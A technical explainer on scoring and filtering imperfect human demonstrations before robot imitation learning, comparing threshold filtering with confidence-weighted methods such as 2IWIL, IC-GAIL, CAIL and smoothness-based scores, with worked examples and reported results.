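# Filtering imperfect human demonstrations by a confidence threshold before imitation learning

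## What does it mean to filter demonstrations by confidence?

In imitation learning, a machine learning agent, such as a robot or a language model, learns a skill from recordings of people performing it. This suits tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. However, the agent also copies any mistakes in the recordings. Confidence filtering is one remedy. Before training, a person or a program estimates how likely each recording is to be worth copying and scores it accordingly. The agent trains only on recordings whose scores reach a threshold.

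Suppose several people teach a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate. They steer the arm by remote control while a computer records its states and their actions many times a second. The *state* s is the situation at one moment, including where the gripper is, whether it is open, and where the bowl is. The *action* a is the command the person gives in that state, such as "two centimeters down" or "close the gripper". A *demonstration* is one complete recorded performance, a sequence s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. A *policy* π is the rule the arm will later use to choose its own action in each state. It is usually a neural network with adjustable numbers θ. A *rollout* is one run of the trained policy in the task. The policy's *success rate* is the share of rollouts that end with the bowl on the plate.

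### Behavior cloning

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes two routes from demonstrations to a policy. One infers a reward that the demonstrators seem to pursue and then optimizes it. The other, behavior cloning, skips the reward and trains the policy directly to predict the demonstrated action from the state. Behavior cloning remains the dominant way of teaching robots to handle objects, according to *Learning from the Best* (2026). It minimizes this loss:

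L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a | s; θ)

The sum runs over all N state-action pairs in the training set, and π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the person actually took. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when this probability is close to 1, because its logarithm is then close to 0, and adds a lot when the probability is tiny. Training adjusts θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible on average. For policies that output one action instead of a distribution, the loss uses a distance in place of the logarithm, often the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

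The formula does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the loss is right for an ideal dataset of what the expert would do, but the usual practice is to apply it to the noisy, imperfect data that people supply.

### What a policy makes of mixed data

In a share p of the demonstrations, the gripper opens while the arm is lifting the bowl, and the bowl falls. If the policy opens the gripper at that moment with probability q, its average loss there is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. A policy flexible enough to fit the data therefore drops the bowl about as often as the demonstrators did. Collecting more demonstrations from the same people does not help, because p stays the same.

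Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same thing in a language model. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on sentences from simulated experts who each knew a fixed fraction of a set of invented facts. When the model sampled answers in proportion to its probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. When it always gave its most probable answer, its accuracy rose a great deal. With 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% correctly. *Transcendence* (2024) explains the gain as a majority vote among the demonstrators, in which the wrong answers differ from one another and the right answer gets the most votes.

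The vote works only if people make mistakes independently, and Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions. If more than half of the demonstrators open the gripper at the same point in the lift, a policy that always takes the most probable action will drop the bowl every time. This is why theoretical work often assumes that most demonstrations are good. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) treats the data as a mixture of expert and non-expert behavior, with an unknown expert share above one half.

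Filtering out bad demonstrations does not fix a policy that fails because it averages good ones. If one person grasps a bowl by its left rim and another by its right, a policy that averages the two movements closes the gripper somewhere in between and misses the rim. To avoid this, the policy needs either a way to represent several options or enough information to tell them apart.

Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, ran nearly the same bowl task described here in a physics simulator. Of 80 demonstrations, 16 were clean. In the other 64, the gripper opened partway through the lift and the arm completed the movement empty. A policy that cloned all 80 succeeded in 3.3% of rollouts, compared with 93.3% for one that cloned only the 16 clean ones. A policy that reproduced the mix of good and bad demonstrations would have succeeded about 20% of the time, but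 this network outputs a single action per state, and the failed majority dominated. Unfiltered training does not always do this badly. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, repeated the setup on three tasks with the same share of bad data, and the unfiltered policies averaged 10.7%, 64.0% and 13.3%. Results on the second task varied widely with the random seed (the standard deviation was 38 points).

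### How small errors grow

Even a policy that predicts the demonstrated actions well can fail, because its own actions determine which states it reaches next. If the gripper ends up a centimeter to the left of where any demonstrator had it, the policy has no data for that position, so its next action is less reliable and can move the gripper further off. Roboticists call this compounding error, and they call the mismatch between the states in the data and the states the policy visits covariate shift.

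The expected loss from a policy's errors can grow roughly with the square of the task's length. If a task takes H steps, and the policy errs with a small probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error, then a first error at step t spoils the remaining H − t steps. Summing over all steps gives an expected loss of about εH²/2 steps. With ε at one in a thousand, a task of 100 steps loses about 5 steps on average and a task of 200 steps about 20. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the same intuition for the quadratic growth, that the learner cannot get back on track. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for continuous actions, such as the movements of an arm, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable physical system. It also finds that expert data from a wide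 enough range of situations avoids this problem.

The standard remedy is DAgger, which runs the policy, has an expert label the states it reached with the correct actions, and trains again on the enlarged dataset. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this as reducing the mismatch between training states and test states. Filtering only removes data, so it can't supply these corrections. Removing bad demonstrations lowers ε because the policy learns from better examples, but it can also remove useful examples of recovery. A person who fumbles the bowl, backs off and grasps it again shows the policy how to recover from a fumble, which a perfect demonstrator never does.

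### Four kinds of imperfection

Demonstrations can be bad in several ways that harm a policy differently. Random noise is wobble around a correct movement, caused by a shaky hand or a jittery joystick. The deviations point in all directions, so they largely cancel out with enough demonstrations. A structural defect is a consistently wrong action at a decisive moment, like the early release of the bowl, and averaging does not remove it.

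Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared random wobble with a structural defect in a simplified simulated task, corrupting 40% of the demonstrations in each case. With shaky actions, tremor, detours and recordings cut short, the policy succeeded in 55.3% of rollouts, compared with 72.0% after training on clean data only. With early releases, it succeeded in 36.0%, compared with 62.7% on clean data. The structural defect therefore lowered success more, by 27 percentage points compared with 17, but the comparison is loose. Each figure averages only three training runs, the two clean-data results differ by nine points although the task was the same, and a recording that stops halfway is not really random wobble.

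Low skill is harder to pin down, because an unskilled demonstration is slower and less consistent but often still succeeds. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recruited six operators, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. In one simulated task, the arm had to pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. Plain behavior cloning reached 58.7% success when trained on 100 demonstrations from the experienced pair and 22.0% on 100 from the inexperienced pair. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason, which is that a novice's actions are less predictable from the state and so harder for a network to fit. They also cite DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions. The developers of OpenVLA,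 a large robot model, sharply reduced DROID's share of their training data after finding that it hurt performance despite its size, though nobody has established why.

Sabotage differs from the rest in that someone intends the harm. A saboteur can record a smooth, competent-looking demonstration that puts the bowl on the edge of the table, and one who knows the scoring method can shape the demonstration to earn a high score. Such demonstrations are usually called "adversarial", but the term covers any demonstration that teaches the wrong task or an unsafe behavior, even by honest mistake. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) applies the term even more broadly, to any demonstration that does not follow the expert's optimal policy. That definition includes a clumsy beginner's attempts, so a method that copes with "adversarial" demonstrations in this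 sense may never have been tested on deliberate sabotage.

### The threshold rule

Number the demonstrations 1 to n and give each one a confidence score cᵢ. The score may come from people who rate the demonstrations or from a computation on the data. Choose a threshold τ. Each demonstration then gets a weight:

wᵢ = 1 if cᵢ ≥ τ, and wᵢ = 0 if cᵢ < τ

Behavior cloning proceeds exactly as before on the demonstrations with weight 1:

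L(θ) = −(1/N′) Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ; θ)

Here the inner sum runs over the steps t of demonstration i, and N′ is the number of state-action pairs left after filtering. Hejna and colleagues state almost the same rule, but with a strict inequality, and they judge a score by how well the resulting policy performs. The score need not be a true probability, because only the order matters for the filter. Many experimenters set τ implicitly by keeping, for example, the top 75%. The rule also works on single state-action pairs, each with its own score.

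Confidence in a demonstration is different from a policy's confidence in its own action, though both are compared with a threshold and papers on both use the term "confidence-based" learning. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) describes an agent that uses the policy's confidence. In each state, its classifier proposes an action and gives a confidence for it. The agent acts alone only if that confidence is above a threshold and the state is close enough to one already demonstrated. Otherwise it stops and requests a new demonstration. Low policy confidence therefore adds data to the training set, whereas filtering removes demonstrations with low scores. The policy's confidence also can't substitute for confidence in the demonstration, because a policy trained on 64 early releases and 16 proper lifts may assign high confidence to opening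 the gripper too early.

Six invented demonstrations of the bowl task, with a threshold of 0.6, show the rule at work.

| Demonstration | What happens | Score c | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean grasp and placement | 0.93 | 1 |
| 2 | Correct, with a slight tremor | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 | Misses the bowl, tries again, places it | 0.58 | 0 |
| 4 | Smooth, but the gripper opens during the lift | 0.66 | 1 |
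| 5 | Puts the bowl on a shelf instead of the plate | 0.35 | 0 |
| 6 | Correct, from an unusual starting corner | 0.47 | 0 |

Demonstrations 4 and 5 are bad. The filter removes demonstration 5, but demonstration 4 is smooth enough to pass. The proportion of bad demonstrations stays at one third, with two of six before filtering and one of three after. Dropping the bowl becomes twice as common, going from one lift in six to one in three. The filter also removes the only example of a recovery and the only example from the far corner. A threshold of 0.7 would have removed the early release as well, leaving two demonstrations to learn from.

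The effect of filtering depends on how accurate the confidence score is, where the threshold is set, and how useful the discarded demonstrations are. The choice of score alone can determine whether filtering helps or harms. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a real-robot test in which some demonstrations had the wrong instruction. Removing the demonstrations flagged by one detection method raised average success from 73.8% to 78.8%, while removing those flagged by another lowered it to 67.5%. A threshold set too low keeps bad data, and one set too high leaves too little data. Even a severe cut can help, though, as *Learning from the Best* reports a 16% higher success rate on a two-armed task after keeping only 50 of 300 demonstrations.

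The value of the discarded data is the easiest of these to overlook, and it depends on the learner. On the square-nut task, Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to 100 from experienced ones. Plain behavior cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, while a recurrent network, which considers recent states as well as the current one, improved from 66.0% to 73.3%. Filtering out the inexperienced operators would therefore have helped the first policy and hurt the second. Parts of a poor demonstration may also be useful. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) is based on the idea that even poor recordings by non-experts contain segments worth keeping, so it filters out low-quality segments instead of whole demonstrations.

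## How can human ratings and rankings supply the confidence?

A filter needs a score for each demonstration, and the most direct way to get one is to ask a person who watches it. Judging a performance is often easier than performing. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses basketball as an example. Professional games average 14.3 turnovers, so flawless recordings are scarce, but an ordinary fan can recognize a bad pass without having the skill to throw a good one.

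### From a rating to a weight

Wu and colleagues define confidence as a probability, and the definition determines how much each piece of data should count in training. Write x for a state-action pair (s, a). They assume that a share α of the pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones:

p(x) = α p_opt(x) + (1 − α) p_non(x)

Here p(x) is how often x occurs in the data, p_opt(x) is how often it occurs when the optimal policy acts, and p_non(x) is how often it occurs under the worse policies. The confidence r(x) is the probability that the pair x came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule, r(x) = α p_opt(x) / p(x), which rearranges to:

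p_opt(x) = (r(x) / α) · p(x)

The left side describes optimal data and p(x) describes the available data, so weighting each pair by r/α lets an imperfect dataset substitute for an optimal one. The share α is the average confidence, so the weights average 1.

If four pairs have confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, their average is α = 0.55, and dividing each confidence by α gives weights of 1.64, 1.45, 0.73 and 0.18. The worst pair still counts, but only one-ninth as much as the best. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 would keep the first two pairs and drop the others.

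This confidence is the probability that an example came from someone who did the whole task properly, not the probability that the action itself was correct. Suppose that 80 people reach for the bowl in the same way, but only 16 then lift it properly, while the other 64 open the gripper during the lift. A reach has a confidence of only 0.2, because four out of five examples come from people who later drop the bowl. Since α is also 0.2, the reach has a weight of 1. Keeping the gripper closed during the lift has a confidence of 1 and a weight of 5, and opening it has a weight of 0. The weighted data therefore contains 80 reaches and 16 × 5 = 80 proper lifts, the same as 80 clean demonstrations.

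A threshold of 0.6 on the same scores would delete every reach, so the policy would never learn to get to the bowl. A human rater would probably cause the opposite distortion by giving the reaches the highest scores, since nothing is wrong with them. Scoring whole demonstrations avoids deleting every reach, because a clean demonstration passes the threshold with its reach included.

### Two methods that need only a few ratings

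Both of Wu and colleagues' methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One is the agent's policy. The other, the discriminator D, receives state-action pairs and estimates the probability that each came from the agent and not from the demonstrations. The agent practices in the task and earns the reward −log D(x), which is high for pairs that the discriminator mistakes for demonstrations. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, until it can no longer tell the two apart. In symbols, the policy minimizes and the discriminator maximizes:

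E_agent[log D(x)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(x))]

Behavior cloning learns only from recorded states, whereas GAIL also gives the agent feedback in the states that its own errors lead to. This requires a great deal of practice, usually in a simulator. GAIL also reproduces bad demonstrations as faithfully as good ones.

The first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), spreads a few ratings over the whole dataset and then weights it:

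1. Estimate α as the mean of the available ratings.
2. Train a classifier on the rated pairs. A pair with rating r counts as r of a good example and 1 − r of a bad one, so its loss is r ℓ(g) + (1 − r) ℓ(−g), where g is the classifier's output and ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).
3. Convert the classifier's output for each unrated pair into a confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−g)).
4. Run GAIL with the weight r/α on every demonstrated pair.

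The unrated pairs also help in step 2. The loss there equals r[ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + ℓ(−g). The last term contains no rating, so the method can average it over all the data, which makes the estimate less noisy.

Any error in the classifier carries over into the weights. The second method, IC-GAIL (GAIL with imperfect demonstration and confidence), avoids this by doing without a classifier. It leaves the demonstrations as they are and adds bad behavior to the agent's side of the comparison. The discriminator compares the data, α p_opt + (1 − α) p_non, with a mixture of the agent's behavior p_θ and the same bad behavior:

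p′ = α p_θ + (1 − α) p_non

If the two mixtures match, their bad parts cancel and the agent behaves optimally. No separate sample of bad behavior is available, but the rated pairs can be used instead if each is weighted by (1 − r)/(1 − α). In the example above, these weights are 0.22, 0.44, 1.33 and 2.00.

When α is small, the agent contributes so little to the mixture that it hardly affects the discriminator. Wu and colleagues therefore replace α in the mixture with the larger of α and a constant τ, which they set to 0.7. They call τ a threshold, but it sets a minimum for the agent's share and is not a confidence threshold for removing demonstrations.

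Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this minimum biases the objective. In their experiments α was about one third, so the agent's share was always 0.7. An agent that matched the demonstrations perfectly under this objective would therefore show a mix of about 48% optimal and 52% bad behavior. IC-GAIL still came close to optimal performance in four of five tasks, which the proof for the unmodified objective does not explain.

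### Simulated raters

The five tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and included making a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a swimmer move forward. For each task, Wu and colleagues trained an optimal policy and saved two weaker versions from earlier in training. The three policies supplied equal numbers of state-action pairs, and 20% of the pairs received ratings, which came to between 4 and 500 rated pairs per task. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds and scaled the results so that 0 meant random behavior and 1 meant optimal.

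2IWIL and IC-GAIL were compared with three versions of GAIL. One used all pairs and ignored confidence, one used only the rated pairs without weights, and one used the rated pairs with weights r/α. Both new methods outperformed all three by a wide margin in most tasks. 2IWIL learned faster, which matters where practice is expensive. The last two versions of GAIL used the same pairs, so comparing them shows the effect of weighting. The weighted version did better in every task, but it still reached only about 0.2 in Walker2d, a two-legged walking task where 2IWIL and IC-GAIL also improved least. None of the GAIL versions discarded pairs below a threshold, so the experiment doesn't compare weighting with filtering.

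Instead of asking people for ratings, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the demonstrations in advance and used its probabilities. The classifier applies the same standard to every pair and estimates exactly the quantity the theory requires. To imitate human error, they added random noise to the ratings in the ant task, and both methods still performed well. However, this noise was independent from pair to pair and averaged zero, so much of it cancels out. The test did not include errors that don't cancel, such as those of people who consistently overrate smooth movements.

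### Rankings instead of probabilities

It is easier to say which of two demonstrations is better than to put a probability on either. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, ask only for a ranking of a few demonstrations and learn the confidences during training. Their method, CAIL, gives every state-action pair an adjustable confidence β that scales its effect on training. An *inner loss* measures how well the model imitates the weighted demonstrations, and an *outer loss* measures how well the result agrees with the ranking. Training repeats three steps:

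1. Take a trial step on the inner loss with the current confidences: θ′ = θ − μ∇L_in(θ, β).
2. Adjust the confidences in the direction that would have made the trial step lower the outer loss: β ← β − η∇L_out(θ′), with the gradient taken with respect to β.
3. Undo the trial step and take a real one with the new confidences.

The constants μ and η set the step sizes. If learning from a pair makes the model match the ranking less closely, step 2 lowers that pair's confidence.

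Zhang and colleagues compare the model with a ranking by using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL is related to GAIL, but its discriminator also provides a reward for each state-action pair. Adding up these rewards gives a predicted total for each ranked demonstration. The outer loss penalizes each pair of demonstrations that the model ranks in the wrong order, by an amount nearly equal to the gap between their totals. If a demonstration that drops the bowl gets a total of 12 and one that places it successfully gets 9, the penalty is about 3.

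Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the outer loss never rises from one step to the next. They also bound how far the confidences β are from settling. The smallest expected squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to β over T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so quadrupling T halves the bound.

The main condition is that the gradients of the two losses align:

∇L_out · ∇L_in ≥ C‖∇L_in‖², for some constant C ≥ 0

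A step that improves imitation must not worsen agreement with the ranking. This condition can fail early in training, when the weights still favor bad demonstrations, and the proof handles such cases by leaving the model unchanged for that step. Even when the confidences settle, they are guaranteed to reproduce the ranking as well as possible only if the outer loss is convex in β, so that the search cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum. Reproducing the ranking also does not determine the confidences uniquely, since many different sets could put all 45 pairs from ten ranked demonstrations in the right order.

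Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on 200 demonstrations per task and ranked ten (5%) of each 200. In Reacher, a simulated two-link arm has to touch a target. In the two robot-arm tasks, one simulated and one real, the arm carries a bottle past an obstacle. The table gives average returns, where higher is better. AIRL is the version without confidence.

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
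|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −62.9 | −34.3 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −120.6 | −52.4 |
| AIRL | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237.0 | −597.8 |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 | 1,526 | −349.5 | −550.2 |
| Best available policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35.4 | −31.1 |

CAIL had the highest average in all four tasks, but its lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant in Ant (p = 0.14) or on the simulated arm (p = 0.10), where both methods succeeded in every trial. For Reacher and the real arm, the paper reports significance tests against other methods that it calls the closest competitors, although 2IWIL comes closer in its table. CAIL's lead over 2IWIL in those two tasks is large compared with the variation between runs, so it is probably real.

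The comparison also put 2IWIL at a disadvantage. 2IWIL requires probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues derived them from the ranking, giving the best demonstration 1, the worst 0 and the others evenly spaced values in between. These values always average 0.5, so no weight can exceed 2. In Reacher and Ant, only a fifth of the demonstrations came from the optimal policy, and accurate confidences could have given those a weight of up to 5. The result shows that a ranking is a poor source of probabilities, but it doesn't establish that 2IWIL is a poor method.

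CAIL needed few rankings. In Reacher, it scored −8.0 with two ranked demonstrations (a single comparison) and −7.8 with all 200 ranked. But these rankings were correct by construction. A human rater could get a single comparison backwards, and a method that relied on it would then have only wrong ranking information.

### Borrowing ratings from another environment

Ratings may be easier to collect in a simulator, or on a simpler robot, than on the robot that needs them. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) learn to score demonstrations in such a source environment and carry the scores over to a target environment, where the states and actions can have different formats. They assume that every action in either environment has an equivalent in the other, and that equivalent actions in matching states lead to matching states.

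The method first trains two networks on the rated source data. An encoder turns each state-action pair into a list of features, and a decoder predicts the confidence from those features. The method then freezes both networks and trains a second encoder to produce features for the target data that a discriminator cannot distinguish from the source features. The original decoder predicts the confidence of the target demonstrations from these new features, and imitation learning weights the demonstrations by those predictions.

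The discriminators compare short sequences as well as single steps, because order helps identify what is happening. In Cao and colleagues' example of two robots making burgers, placing the bottom bun looks much like placing the lettuce or the top bun, but only the bottom bun comes first. Another set of discriminators matches the predicted confidences in the two environments.

One test used a simulated arm with seven joints as the source and the same arm with two joints disabled as the target. The task was to reach the center of a plate, and the data mixed optimal demonstrations with ones that ran out of time. GAIL succeeded in 42.8% of trials without confidence scores, 92.8% with the transferred scores, and 100% with the true target confidences. In a version with states that were harder to align, the rates were 21.2%, 52.4% and 59.6%.

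Transferring confidence poorly can harm imitation. When Cao and colleagues matched only the features of single steps in the easier version, success fell to 31.2%, below GAIL without confidence. Matching the predicted confidences also carries a risk, because it pushes the target scores toward the same spread as the source scores, even if the target demonstrations are much worse. When the experimenters tested this by varying the source mixture, the return in the ant task fell modestly, from 1,525 to about 1,350, as the mixture moved away from the target's.

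### What human ratings cost

The raters' workload depends on what they judge. Suppose that 80 bowl demonstrations last ten seconds each and contain 20 state-action pairs per second. Rating a fifth of the 16,000 pairs, as in Wu and colleagues' design, would take 3,200 judgments. Scoring each demonstration once would take 80, and ranking 5% of the demonstrations, or four, would take at most six pairwise comparisons. Judging whole demonstrations takes less work but locates mistakes less precisely, because a low score for a demonstration also counts against its good parts.

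In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts each scored more than 6,000 robot recordings from 1 to 10, based on task completion, smoothness, collisions and efficiency. That made at least 60,000 scores and, with about 12 hours of recordings, roughly 120 hours of viewing, which few projects could manage. The experts agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between one expert's ranking and that of the other nine. Reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for a single expert's scores and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

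Far fewer people can provide most of that gain. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, k raters have a reliability of 0.88k / (1 + 0.88(k − 1)), which gives 0.94 for two and 0.96 for three. The ratings also contained information that a success label lacks, as success alone had a correlation of only 0.53 with the experts' scores. Human raters in general are probably less reliable than these figures suggest, because the experts shared a detailed set of criteria and 37% of the recordings were failures, which are easier to agree on than differences among successes. Liu and colleagues used the scores to train and test an automatic evaluator, so their results do not show how much a policy would gain from the scores.

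### Cautious and generous raters

Raters who agree on the order of demonstrations can still use the scale differently. Zhang and colleagues note that a careful demonstrator may assign the same demonstration lower confidence than an optimistic one would. People also prefer different scales. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated clips of simulated robots and could choose their own number of categories, from two to about ten.

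The effect depends on how training uses the scores. Suppose a cautious rater halves the four confidences from the earlier example, to 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. The average halves too, so the weights r/α stay the same and 2IWIL should perform almost as well. A filter with a fixed threshold of 0.6 would discard all four. IC-GAIL would also perform worse, because the best pair's weight in the sample of bad behavior would rise from 0.22 to 0.76.

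If a generous rater adds 0.1 to every score, that filter's choices stay the same, but the worst pair's weight r/α rises from 0.18 to 0.31. Mixing raters is worse because it can change the ranking. If the cautious rater scores the best pair (0.45) and the generous one scores the third (0.50), the third ranks higher, and neither weighting nor a different threshold can fix that. Ranking each rater's demonstrations separately and keeping the same top share from each removes the difference in scale, provided the raters saw similar mixtures of good and bad demonstrations.

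### Ratings in recent practice

Training on real human ratings predates the current robot datasets. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained agents by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of single recordings, without asking for comparisons. In 2026, researchers also use human scores to select or label robot demonstrations, usually on coarse scales.

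*IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 simulated manipulation tasks, is the clearest example of a threshold on human ratings. It kept only demonstrations that annotators scored at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. A vision-language model then checked these for anomalies, and a person made the final decision. About 14,000 demonstrations remained. The experiments compare models and policies on the benchmark, so they don't measure the filter's effect.

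An experiment at the robotics company Physical Intelligence provides evidence that such scores matter for the trained policy. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) annotated demonstrations of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of them. When models didn't receive the quality labels as input, adding lower-rated data could reduce their performance. The ratings had therefore identified data that could make an ordinary model worse, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of people's quality judgments from that of speed. Models that received the labels kept improving as the dataset grew. Ai and colleagues describe filtering as laborious and specific to each task.

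Some annotators now rate the parts of a demonstration instead of giving it a single score. For *FLORA* (2026), annotators recorded when each action in an episode started and ended, and labeled the action as success, normal, suboptimal or failure. These labels can separate a good grasp from the early release that follows it, but annotators have to fill in a table of timed entries for every episode.

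Other projects save labor by replacing human raters. *RoboDemo* (2026) draws on 10,000 robot demonstrations and uses more than 45,000 judgments from GPT-6, in the form of grades from 1 to 5 and pairwise preferences. The grades estimate how useful a demonstration is as a reference for another task, not the chance that it succeeds, so a threshold on them would select for relevance as well as quality.

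## How can confidence be computed without human ratings?

A program can score demonstrations without human raters if it has some other sign of quality. Researchers have mainly used three: how well an action agrees with the rest of the data, how smooth the movement is, and how well a policy trained on the data performs. The first two can be computed from the recordings alone. To measure performance, someone also has to run the policy on a robot and note whether it succeeds.

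### Agreement with the rest of the data

If most people keep the gripper closed in a certain state and a few open it, the few are probably making a mistake. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a weight. They train a policy by ordinary behavior cloning and then train a new policy on the same data, multiplying each pair's loss by the probability that the old policy gives to the demonstrated action:

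L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ π_old(a | s) · log π(a | s; θ)

The new policy then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats for five rounds in all. In each round, Sasaki and Yamashina split the data into five parts, train a separate network on each part, and average the five networks' probabilities.

The method amplifies whichever action is most common in the data, whether or not it is correct. Suppose 70% of the actions recorded in one state close the gripper and 30% open it. The first policy learns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Weighting each recorded action by its learned probability gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for closing and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for opening, so the second policy closes the gripper with probability 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. After five rounds, the probability is about 0.99. If only 40% of the recorded actions had closed the gripper, five rounds would have reduced the probability of closing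 it to 0.12.

Sasaki and Yamashina tested the method on simulated robots that had to move forward. The demonstrations came from an expert policy, with some of its actions replaced by bad ones. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is the expert, plain behavior cloning averaged 0.20 over four tasks. Reweighting a single network raised the average to 0.37, averaging five cloned networks without reweighting raised it to 0.44, and the full method raised it to 0.75. Its scores ranged from 0.36 for a two-legged walker to 1.06 for a running cheetah.

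Another experiment mixed data with error rates from 5% to 100%, so slightly more than half of the actions were random. The method still matched the expert in all three tasks. So did 2IWIL, which had confidence labels and could practice in the simulator. Random actions scatter over the whole range of possible movements, so the expert's action can remain the most common one even when it is in the minority. Performance was worse when the bad action was always the same, a command of zero. The method uses about 25 times as much computation as ordinary behavior cloning.

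DemInf, the scoring method that Hejna and colleagues proposed in their paper on mutual information, measures agreement differently. The mutual information between states and actions is:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A), the entropy of the actions, measures how varied they are. H(A | S) measures how uncertain the action remains once the state is known. Suppose an operator issues the commands "open" and "close" equally often. If the state always determines which one, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is 0 if the operator chooses at random or always issues the same command. DemInf therefore gives higher scores to people who do varied things but respond to the same situation in the same way. It compresses the states and actions with a neural network, estimates the mutual information from the distances between neighboring data points, and ranks the demonstrations by their scores.

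A consistent mistake is also predictable, so a high score does not rule out a structural defect. The score can also penalize a good strategy for being less regular than a bad one. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, in which a real robot arm had to tuck a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the box into place, and in 40 the operator first picked it up and set it down in front of the shelf. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the box so that sliding no longer worked. DemInf rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations lower, and the policy trained on its selection kept sliding the box. DemInf could not have detected the change from the recordings, because sliding still worked when they were made.

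### Smoothness of movement

Beginners hesitate, tremble and overcorrect, which appears in recordings as rapid changes in speed. *Learning from the Best* presents RINSE, a pair of scores that rank demonstrations higher when they contain fewer of these changes.

Spectral arc length (SAL) comes from rehabilitation science. It starts with the speed of the gripper over time, which a Fourier transform splits into oscillations of different frequencies. If f_k is the k-th frequency and L_k is the logarithm of that oscillation's strength, plotting L against f gives a curve. The score is the length of this curve with a minus sign:

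SAL = −Σ √((f_k − f_{k−1})² + (L_k − L_{k−1})²)

Scores closer to zero mean smoother movement. For example, a curve that falls in a straight line from 8 to 0 over 6 hertz has length 10, so its score is −10. If a tremor raises the curve's value at 4.5 hertz from 2 to 6 but leaves the curve unchanged up to 3 hertz, the length grows to 13.7 and the score falls to −13.7.

Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) compares the recorded path with a smoothed copy of itself. The program cuts the recording wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact, fits simple curves to the pieces, and measures the average distance between the recording and those curves. A low average distance means the movement was smooth. Cutting at the contacts reduces the penalty for the abrupt changes that naturally occur when a gripper touches something.

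*Learning from the Best* justifies the filter by splitting the squared error of behavior cloning into the policy's own error and the variance of the actions that people took in the same state. No policy can reduce this variance. If half the demonstrations have a variance of 1, the other half have a variance of 9, and both halves have the same average action, the combined variance is 5. Removing the noisier half lowers the variance to 1 but also halves the data.

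The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained on the smoothest demonstrations and on all of them. The last two tasks used a real robot.

| Task and operators | Kept | SAL | TED | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut, mixed skill | 50 of 300 | 72 | 75 | 76 |
| Square nut, better operators | 50 of 100 | 82 | 82 | 78 |
| Tool hanging, proficient operators | 100 of 200 | 71 | 58 | 63 |
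| Two-armed transport, mixed skill | 50 of 300 | 55 | 46 | 39 |
| Two-armed transport, better operators | 25 of 50 | 54 | 36 | 42 |
| Pushing a block | 100 of 200 | 84 | 88 | 68 |
| Pick and place | 40 of 80 | 68 | 76 | 76 |

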